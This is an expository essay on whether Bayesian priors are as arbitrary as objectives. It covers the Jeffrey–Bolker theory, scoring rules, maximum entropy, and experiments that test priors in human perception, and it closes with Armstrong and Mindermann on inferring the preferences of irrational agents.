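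The reply shows that the fourth account need not change anyone's behaviour. This is also a weakness, because choices depend only on the product of how strongly someone believes in a world and how much they care about it, so no choice could favour Dai's account over the first one. The account also doesn't explain why simple rules work, which was the reader's reason for using them. If all worlds are equally real, simple rules fail in many of them.

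### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

In the umbrella problem, we assign probabilities to the weather and losses to combinations of weather and action. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without this division, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that people in this theory rank events, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Every event has a probability and a utility, and its utility is the average utility of the ways it might come about. The utility of the swim depends on the probability of getting cramp, and the utility of getting cramp depends on the probability of drowning. However finely we describe an event, its utility still depends on our beliefs.

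In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski draws each event in the theory as an arrow, crediting Vladimir Nesov with the underlying observation and Scott Garrabrant with the geometry. The arrow's horizontal length is the event's probability P, and its height is Q, the probability times the utility. To combine two events that can't both happen, we add their arrows. An event's utility is the slope of its arrow, so a person prefers events whose arrows have greater slopes. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle doesn't change their order as long as none of them passes the vertical, so the rotated picture represents the same preferences with different probabilities and utilities.

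In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between two paths in one of two equally probable worlds. In the left world, the left path leads to a golden city (utility 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the right world, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller also thinks they are equally likely to go left or right. The transformation below is simpler than a pure rotation because the probabilities still add up to 1. It replaces P with P − Q/2 and leaves Q unchanged, which multiplies each probability by 1 − U/2 and divides each utility U by the same number.

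| Event | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, left world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left path, right world | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right path, left world | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right path, right world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.29 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.22 |

The traveller prefers the left path under both descriptions. But in the new description, bad outcomes are more probable, and the traveller's choice is evidence about the world. The probability of the left world is 0.29 after going left and 0.67 after going right. Demski accepts that this is strange and regards it as a surprising consequence of the axioms.

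Bolker proved exactly how much freedom there is. If we set the average utility of all events to zero, the allowed changes multiply the probability of each event by 1 + kU for some number k, apart from changes in the unit of utility, and 1 + kU has to be positive for every event. This is far more restrictive than the umbrella rescaling, in which any positive weights would do:

- Two events with equal utility keep the same relative probability. If the traveller doesn't care whether a certain coin lands heads, no transformation can change the probability of heads.
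- If utilities have no upper or lower limit, k has to be zero and the probabilities are fixed.
- A person's preferences rule out most priors. Suppose they prefer A to B and B to D, but prefer "B or D" to "A or D", where no two of these events can happen together. If the three events were equally probable, this would be impossible, whatever the utilities. The preferences make sense if A is unlikely, for example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and utilities of 3, 2 and 0.

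So someone's preferences constrain the prior, and changing the prior a great deal requires changing the preferences too.

We could also require that the traveller's choice of path not be evidence about the world. In this example, only the original probabilities satisfy that condition. Savage's theory includes such a condition, because its probabilities for states don't depend on the action. It also assumes that people have preferences about arbitrary gambles, such as having fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Broome points out that a coin toss couldn't cause fine weather, so people have to imagine choices that nobody could offer them. Savage's theory determines the prior more tightly than Jeffrey's partly because it requires people to have more preferences.

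Broome is interested in social choice, where separating wants from beliefs matters in practice. Suppose each member of a society has consistent preferences. If the society's preferences are also consistent, and it prefers whatever every member prefers, then all the members must assign the same probabilities. This holds in Savage's theory, and in Jeffrey's under strong extra assumptions. Since people rarely agree on probabilities, some economists suggest that governments should respect what citizens want but not what they believe. Governments would then have to separate the two, and the example of the swim shows why this may be impossible in principle.

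### What data can correct

The most familiar reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that data can correct a bad prior but not a bad goal. The umbrella problem shows why this is right. Once Anna and Ben know that it is raining, only one hypothesis is left, so the weights c(h) no longer matter and both take an umbrella. But someone who loves getting wet would still leave it at home, whatever they learned about the weather. An objective ranks the actions under each hypothesis and determines how much is at stake under one hypothesis compared with another. Only these relative stakes are interchangeable with the prior, and they are also the part of the objective that data make irrelevant.

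A prior is therefore as arbitrary as an objective only with respect to these stakes. The objective also determines how actions rank under a known hypothesis, and nothing in the prior corresponds to that ranking.

With few observations, however, the data may not correct a mistaken prior in time. Suppose it rains on either 20 or 50 percent of days, independently from day to day. Three dry days favour the lower figure by only about 4 to 1. If the lower figure is correct but a person starts out favouring the higher one by 100 to 1, it takes about 24 typical days for them to consider the two equally likely. A decision after three days depends mostly on the prior and on how much the person thinks is at stake in each case.

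Waiting doesn't help at all with a prior of zero, or with explanations that predict the same data, like those for the two plants. It also doesn't help a doctor who is too pessimistic to try the new treatment.

### Paying for accurate predictions

Another reply is that we can score a prior on its predictions, whereas nothing comparable exists for a goal. Suppose Anna and Ben each state a probability q of rain and pay a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. If one unit of the penalty is equally bad in all weather, the best strategy is to report one's true belief, so Anna says 0.2 and Ben says 0.5. If the value of the unit varies with the weather, the best report is

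q = P(rain) × v(rain) / [P(rain) × v(rain) + P(dry) × v(dry)]

where v is how bad a unit of penalty is in that weather. With Ben's rescaled losses, v is 0.4 in rain and 1.6 in dry weather. His best report is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, the same as Anna's. Scoring has the same weakness as betting, since someone has to pay the score in some unit.

A scoring rule works better for testing a forecaster's record than for inferring what the forecaster thinks. If it rains on 20 percent of days, always saying 0.2 gives an average log loss of 0.72 bits, and always saying 0.5 gives 1 bit. Someone comparing the two records doesn't need to know what either forecaster values. Every scoring rule that rewards honesty, including the squared penalty and log loss, favours the true frequency over any other fixed forecast.

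The squared penalty and log loss don't always agree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better, so choosing a score again means choosing an objective. If it rains on 5 percent of days, always forecasting a probability of 0.001 beats always forecasting 0.15 under the squared penalty, but loses under log loss, which penalizes near-certain forecasts more heavily when they are wrong. Scoring also requires a long record, which people lack when trials are few. It can therefore justify a prior used on many similar problems, such as the pen-stroke prior on new alphabets, but it does little to justify one about a single new drug.

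### Symmetry and maximum entropy

Some statisticians hope to fix the prior by a rule, so that nobody has to choose it. The oldest rule is symmetry. If we have no reason to expect one face of a die more than another, each gets a probability of 1/6. The physicist Edwin Jaynes extended this with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, among those that fit what we know. If we know only that a die's average roll is 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die, the rule gives a six a probability of 0.35 and a one a probability of 0.05.

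But a problem can have more than one symmetry. Suppose a factory cuts square tiles with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, half the tiles have sides shorter than 1 cm. If every area up to 4 cm² is equally likely, only a quarter do. Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that gives equivalent priors whichever quantity we use to describe the unknown. But his prior, like the minimax estimate, depends on the plan for collecting the data. Suppose someone tosses a coin and gets three heads and then a tail. Jeffreys's rule gives the next toss a 0.70 chance of heads if the plan was to toss the coin four times, and a 0.78 chance if the plan was to stop at the first tail.

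These rules work well when we know which symmetry applies. After a thorough shuffle, every order of a pack of cards is nearly equally probable, so a prior that treats them equally isn't arbitrary. But we know this from experience with shuffling. Without such knowledge, someone still has to choose which description of the possibilities to treat impartially. We can also apply symmetry to goals just as easily, for example by giving every patient's recovery the same weight, so having a symmetry rule doesn't by itself make priors less arbitrary than objectives.

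### Whether consistency is enough

The argument from choices assumes that a prior's only role is to help produce choices. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, think beliefs should meet a higher standard. They describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he applies Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors can't recognise his talent. Most people would call him deluded, even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

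They argue that we can criticise beliefs in ways we can't criticise tastes. It is irrational to believe that smoking is harmless, but not to like the smell of tobacco. A woman who buys a painting may be wrong about how likely it is to be stolen, but not about which painting she likes best. Two people who always make the same choices may therefore not be equally reasonable, because one may hold a belief that the evidence contradicts and have losses that happen to compensate for it. We couldn't learn their reasons by watching them pick up umbrellas, but we can ask them.

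Gilboa and his co-authors also argue that consistency can demand too much. Economists often assume that a rational person has a prior over a complete description of everything relevant. But any information that might help someone choose that prior is already part of the description, so it can affect only the posterior, and nothing is left on which to base the prior. Gilboa and his co-authors conclude that it can be rational not to have a single prior when information is scarce. They don't object to Bayesian methods for limited problems, especially when people have met similar ones before.

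This criticism refutes the claim that any consistent prior is as good as any other, but it doesn't supply a standard for the first prior. In *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, Schwarz looks for one in the aim of believing what is true. If we took that aim literally, the best prior would give every truth a probability of 1. Someone with that prior would be well informed but not rational, because it is irrational to be certain that space-time is curved before seeing any evidence. Schwarz therefore suggests that a rational prior leads to the truth across all the ways the world could easily have been. But how easily the world could have been different, before any evidence, is a question about prior probability, so we end up judging other priors by our own.

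Schwarz compares this with subjectivism in ethics, the view that moral judgements express what we value. A subjectivist can say that torturing kittens would be wrong even if we enjoyed it, because we judge the imagined case by the values we actually have. In the same way, we can call a strange prior irrational even while imagining that we held it. Schwarz finds the position peculiar in both cases and would like a better one, but doesn't know how to find one.

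## Testing for priors in human perception and judgement

Psychologists and neuroscientists use Bayesian models to explain how people see, move and reason, and some have concluded that people are close to optimal. But, as with Anna's and Ben's umbrellas, behaviour may reveal only the product of a prior and a loss. A researcher who can choose both after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so a serious test has to fix part of the model beforehand.

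### Reaching with a hidden shift

Körding and Wolpert (2004), in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, created the prior themselves. Ten people reached for a target 20 cm away without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the finger, but it vanished at the start of each reach, and the computer shifted it to the right by a random amount. The shifts followed a bell curve with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the cursor reappeared for a tenth of a second, giving people a glimpse they could use to steer it onto the target.

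The glimpse was a sharp dot on half the reaches. The other half were split equally between a moderately blurred cloud, a very blurred cloud and no glimpse. People saw where the cursor ended up only on reaches with a sharp glimpse. Each person made 2,000 reaches, and Körding and Wolpert analysed the last 1,000. Afterwards, all ten people said they had been unaware of the shift.

Körding and Wolpert compared three explanations:

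- People trust the glimpse and correct for the whole shift they see. Blur then makes their reaches more variable but doesn't change the average.
- People learn a fixed correction from their errors. They can learn it only from sharp glimpses, so they use the same correction whatever the blur.
- People combine the glimpse with the prior, and rely more on the prior when the glimpse is blurred.

If the error in the glimpse has standard deviation σ, the Bayesian estimate is

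estimate = w × 1 cm + (1 − w) × shift seen, with w = σ² / (σ² + 0.5²)

The table uses the values of σ that Körding and Wolpert inferred from people's reaches.

| Glimpse | σ (cm) | Weight on the prior | Estimate after seeing a 2 cm shift | Mean squared error, Bayesian | Mean squared error, trusting the glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.66 cm | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Moderately blurred | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.36 cm | 0.16 | 0.45 |
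| Very blurred | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.28 cm | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| None | – | 1 | 1.00 cm | 0.25 | – |

People did rely more on the prior as the blur increased. When they got no glimpse, they pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target on average, which almost exactly cancelled the mean shift.

This is a strong test because the researchers could not adjust the prior to fit the results. The prior implies that the average error should be zero when the shift is exactly 1 cm, whatever the blur, and the data could have contradicted this. But the researchers estimated σ from the same reaches by assuming that people were Bayesian. The experiment therefore shows that blur changes the weights in the right direction, but does not establish that the weights are optimal, as Körding and Wolpert acknowledge. To test optimality, they would have needed to measure each person's visual uncertainty before it mixed with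 a prior, but even a newcomer to the task already has some prior.

People also had a thousand practice reaches to learn the prior, so the experiment tests how they use one uncertain glimpse after long experience, not how they learn a new distribution in a few trials.

Six other people faced cursor shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart. Their reaches fitted a Bayesian model with two clusters 4.8 ± 0.8 cm apart. But in this version the glimpse always had the same blur and people always saw where the cursor ended up, so they could have learned a suitable correction from their errors without representing a prior.

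Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021), in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, analysed the original data reach by reach and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that people responded less to the glimpse when it was small and sharp, and that recent trials influenced them too much. They attribute the Bayesian pattern to averaging over trials, which can indeed mislead. Someone who always expects the previous shift to recur will also point 1 cm to the left on average when there is no glimpse, but their mean squared error will be 0.50, twice that of someone who has learned the distribution. Other researchers reproduced the main behavioural findings in 2018, but a replication alone may not settle a dispute about how to analyse such data.

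### An assumed prior for slow movement

Moving objects often seem slower when their contrast is low. In 2002, Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained several motion illusions with a prior that favours slow, smooth movement. In a simple version of the model, the prior is a bell curve centred on zero speed with standard deviation s, and the visual measurement has noise σ. The average perceived speed is then

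true speed × s² / (s² + σ²)

Suppose an object moves at 10 degrees per second and s is also 10. With σ = 5, the object appears to move at 8 degrees per second. If low contrast raises σ to 10, it appears to move at 5.

The explanation is elegant, but no experimenter set this prior. Doubling s and both values of σ would leave the average perceived speeds unchanged, so we can't infer from the illusion how strongly people expect slow movement. The simple model also predicts that lower contrast always makes things look slower, but in 2006 Peter Thompson, Kevin Brooks and Stephen Hammett reported that some fast patterns look faster at low contrast. A modeller could accommodate this result by changing the prior or the likelihood at high speeds, but only after the original model had failed to predict it.

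### The "just-so stories" debate

In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, the practice of explaining behaviour by what would be rational while neglecting the mechanisms that produce it. A year later, Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that researchers had often chosen priors, likelihoods and utilities to fit results they already had. If the results had been different, they wrote, someone would have built a different Bayesian model and again concluded that people were nearly optimal. They also complained that researchers rarely compared these models with simpler ones. A rule of thumb that works reasonably well will predict much the same behaviour as the optimal rule, so a good fit to the optimal rule is weak evidence that people use it.

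Bowers and Davis accept that Bayes' rule is the right way to calculate probabilities, and they illustrate it with a medical problem in which both the prior and the likelihood are known. Suppose 0.5 percent of patients have a cancer, and a blood test detects 99.5 percent of cases but gives a positive result for 1 percent of healthy people. After a positive test, the probability of cancer is only 33 percent. In one study of problems like this, 22 percent of general practitioners correctly estimated the low probability of disease. In another, 95 of 100 doctors gave roughly the test's detection rate, as if the prior didn't matter. People may therefore be much closer to Bayesian when they move a finger than when they reason about percentages.

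Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that modellers rarely set out to show that people are optimal. Modellers work out the best solution to a problem in order to explain why people behave as they do, and behaviour can be optimal only relative to assumptions about the problem. Griffiths and colleagues also distinguished models from frameworks. Experiments can refute a particular Bayesian model but not the Bayesian approach in general, just as no single experiment could refute the germ theory of disease. A framework survives if it keeps producing models whose new predictions succeed.

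Griffiths and his co-authors deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. The designer of a neural network also chooses its structure, learning rule and training data, while a Bayesian at least has to state the prior openly. For example, people recognise common words faster, and the time depends roughly on the logarithm of a word's frequency. Some network models include this logarithm because it fits the data, whereas a Bayesian model by Dennis Norris, one of the co-authors, derives the effect from a prior based on how often each word occurs.

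In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) pointed out that Weiss and his co-authors had titled their paper "Motion illusions as optimal percepts", which does sound like a claim of optimality. They added that even an explanation of why people behave as they do needs evidence for its particular prior, because another prior and likelihood might fit the behaviour equally well.

A word's frequency can be counted and the computer's shifts are on record, so a critic can check those priors without looking at the behaviour they are meant to explain. The strength of the slow-movement prior needs the same kind of independent evidence, an issue raised in the rejoinder that the reply leaves unresolved.

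### Estimating the prior from behaviour

One way to get such evidence is to work backwards from people's answers. Paninski (2005), in *Nonparametric inference of prior probabilities from Bayes-optimal behavior*, assumes that the experimenter already knows the likelihood and the loss. If a person gives answer a after data x, then a must have done at least as well as every alternative z:

Σₕ P(h) P(x | h) [L(h, a) − L(h, z)] ≤ 0

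Each answer therefore rules out some priors. Since the conditions are linear in P(h), linear programming, a standard and fast method, can find a prior that satisfies them all or show that none exists.

Suppose someone estimates that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, sees it land heads, and lowers the estimate to 0.4. If the loss is squared error and the tosses are independent with a fixed chance of heads θ, no prior can justify this change. The new estimate should be the prior average of θ² divided by the prior average of θ, which is never below the prior average of θ. So if the likelihood and loss are fixed, the claim that people are Bayesian can fail whatever prior they are assumed to have.

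Paninski tested the method on a simulated person who expected most coins to be biased one way or the other. After 150 tosses, the method recovered the two peaks in that person's prior. He left the harder problem of estimating both the prior and the loss for later work.

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out when this is possible. They consider tasks such as reproducing the angle of a striped pattern, and assume that the loss is the size of the error raised to some unknown power p. If all the measurements are equally noisy and the noise is small, the prior and the power are confounded. A model with power p₁ behaves the same as one with power p₂ if

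new prior ∝ old prior × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Here J measures how precisely the visual system encodes each angle. Suppose people can distinguish angles near the vertical twice as finely as slanted ones, which makes J four times as large there. A model with p = 8 then behaves the same as one with squared error (p = 2) if its prior odds of a vertical pattern over a slanted one are eight times those of the squared-error model.

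Varying the noise usually removes the ambiguity, because different combinations of prior and loss predict different changes in people's errors as the noise grows. Hahn and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which Vincent de Gardelle and others showed people patterns for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With data from one viewing time, loss functions that raised the error to many different powers fitted almost equally well. With all five viewing times and nearly 10,000 trials, the best fit had a high power, such as 8, and a nearly flat prior, whereas many earlier models had assumed squared error. The flat prior matched the distribution of angles in the experiment, while the precision of people's vision matched the distribution of angles in everyday scenes.

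This is consistent with the umbrella example, in which any positive weights could move between the prior and the loss, because Hahn and colleagues allow the loss to depend only on the size of the error. An observer who cares more about errors near the vertical falls outside their theorem. The theorem also has exceptions. When people judge time intervals, their uncertainty grows in proportion to the interval, and if their prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, varying the noise doesn't help. For this case, Hahn and colleagues suggest also changing people's prior by changing the range of intervals they experience.

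### Using the prior in a second task

If a prior represents what a person expects of the world, it should explain their behaviour in more than one task. A prior that explains behaviour in only one task may just be a summary of that behaviour. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) tested whether priors hold across tasks in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, using computer-generated faces that varied along two dimensions of shape.

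Ten people did two tasks. In one, they chose the more familiar of two faces, which under the model means choosing the face with the higher prior probability. In the other, they picked the odd one out of three faces. On 90 percent of these trials, the three faces were equally different from one another, so people could not choose by physical similarity. Their priors could still determine the choice, because someone who has seen many faces of a certain kind is more likely to take a small difference between two of them as a sign of two different people than as a visual error.

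The researchers estimated each person's prior separately from each task. The priors differed greatly between people but were similar for the same person across the two tasks. A prior estimated from the familiarity task predicted that person's odd-one-out choices as accurately as one estimated from the odd-one-out task itself. Replacing each prior with a single bell curve of the same mean and spread made the predictions worse, so the finer details of its shape mattered. When a trial was repeated, people gave the same answer only 76 percent of the time in the familiarity task and 62 percent in the odd-one-out task, which limits how accurate any prediction could be.

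This result is hard to dismiss as an explanation made up after the fact, because the second task could have shown that the prior was wrong. But it comes from only ten people, and it doesn't show that their priors matched the faces they had seen. It is evidence that people carry a stable prior from task to task, whether or not that prior is accurate.

Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*. They argue that any inductive bias looks probabilistic under some set of assumptions. For example, a driver might judge a car's speed by averaging a measurement with the usual speed on that road, giving the usual speed a weight of a/(1 + a), where a is larger in poor visibility. This is exactly the Bayesian estimate for a bell-curve prior with variance 1 and noise with variance a, even though the driver may know nothing about probability.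 It is also Körding and Wolpert's formula, with a equal to σ²/0.25. More generally, finding the most probable value is the same as minimising a loss with a penalty, as in the lasso, so an experiment can't tell the two apart.

Their proposed test has three steps:

1. Use a person's behaviour in one task to estimate the probabilities they assign.
2. Teach them a new task under a narrow range of conditions, such as clear views only.
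3. Test them on the new task under conditions in which they have never practised it, and compare their answers with the predictions of probability theory.

The new task has to require more than a best guess. Suppose people learn, with a clear view, that a prize equals the square of a distance. If a blurred view then suggests a distance of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the expected prize is 3² + 2² = 13, but someone who squares their best guess will expect 9. If people who have practised only with clear views answer 13, that is hard to explain unless they are averaging over a distribution. Lippl and colleagues also want evidence that uncertainty has the same effect whatever causes it, since a person may just have learned to distrust their eyes in fog.

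Few experiments meet this standard. In 2008, Louise Whiteley and Maneesh Sahani found that people made nearly optimal choices when different answers carried different rewards, even without immediate feedback from which to learn the right responses. Lippl and colleagues regard this as consistent with probabilistic reasoning. They are less persuaded by a 2014 experiment that combined a bell-curve prior with squared error, because the best guess and the average are the same in that case.

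In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev (2026) propose testing the narrower claim that the mind's own procedure uses Bayes' rule. They suggest an experiment on tilted patterns with four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast. Models that make the same predictions in a simpler experiment should make different ones across these 64 conditions. Studies of people's confidence in what they have seen, including two by Xue, Rahnev and Medha Shekhar from 2024 and 2025, have so far favoured models in which confidence depends on the strength of the evidence, without using Bayes' rule. Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary. They add that repeated failures would refute only the idea that people solve the problem by applying Bayes' rule, not Bayesian accounts of the problem itself.

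### Counting the cost of thinking

Exact inference is often intractable, so few modellers now believe that people compute full posteriors. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed resource-rational analysis in 2020 to keep the idea of optimality. On this approach, the best way of thinking is the one with the highest expected utility after a deduction for the time and effort it uses.

Suppose one of two answers has a posterior probability of 0.7. A person can't compute this number, but can draw samples from the posterior, each favouring one of the answers, and choose the answer that most of them favour. A correct answer is worth 1.

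| Samples | Chance of being right | Net value if a sample costs 0.02 | Net value if a sample costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.554 | 0.584 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.585 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.510 | 0.580 |

An exact Bayesian would be right 70 percent of the time, but if each sample reduces the payoff by 0.02, a person should stop after one, which leads to the same choices as Thompson sampling. If each sample reduces the payoff by 0.01, they should take five. The theory can explain why sensible people make errors, but it adds another quantity that researchers could adjust to fit the data. To test the theory, they have to measure this reduction independently, or change it and predict how behaviour will respond.

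Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that such models can't show people to be rational in the sense philosophers usually mean. His main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. The model assumes that people mentally simulate the tower, with some uncertainty about where the bricks are. Its designers estimated that people run only three to seven simulations. A physicist using this method would run vastly more, and would call it an approximation because enough runs bring the answer as close to the truth as desired. Levy thinks it is a mistake to say that the mind approximates Bayes' rule just because the model uses an algorithm that approximates it elsewhere.

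In one experiment, people judged it more likely that a tower would fall and its red bricks would land in front of the blue ones than that the tower would fall at all. This is inconsistent with any set of probabilities, because the first outcome includes the tower falling. Defenders of the model suggest that people save effort by simulating only part of the scene. Levy accepts that this may explain the error, but says it doesn't make the resulting beliefs rational.

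He also objects that resource-rational analysis changes the question. Bayesian philosophers ask whether a person's beliefs fit the evidence, while Lieder and Griffiths ask whether a person uses limited resources well to achieve their goals. Both standards are useful. A person who stops after one sample may be making the best use of their time, but they are still wrong if they believe the sample settled the question.

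### Inferring goals when people make mistakes

People's goals also become harder to infer once we allow that they reason imperfectly. Paninski's method and Hahn and colleagues' theorem both assume that people minimise expected loss. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They imagine an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation and wants to divide this behaviour into an objective and a planner, the procedure that turns the objective into actions.

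Anna takes an umbrella when rain threatens. She may dislike getting wet and choose well, love getting wet and reliably choose whatever serves that goal worst, or want nothing and follow a habit. All three explanations fit everything she does, so we can't tell which is right by observing her further.

We might hope that a simplicity prior, which favours explanations with short descriptions, would select the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann show why it doesn't:

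1. A computer can work out Anna's behaviour from any complete description of her objective and planner. No such description can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that. One is that she has no goals and simply behaves this way. Another is that she is a perfect planner whose only goal is to behave in exactly this way.
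3. These absurd explanations are therefore within a fixed number of bits of the simplest one possible.

A realistic account of Anna would probably be longer, because it has to describe both what she values and how she goes wrong. Even if the observer found it, reversing both the objective and the planner would take only a few more bits. The reversed account would fit equally well, but Anna would want the opposite of everything she really wants.

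Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from behaviour or simplicity alone. People routinely make such assumptions about one another. When they see a chess player lose a queen, they don't conclude that the player wanted to lose it. As with Solomonoff's prior, the "fixed number of bits" depends on the language of description. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Anna is the shortest, but only if they already knew which explanation was sensible.
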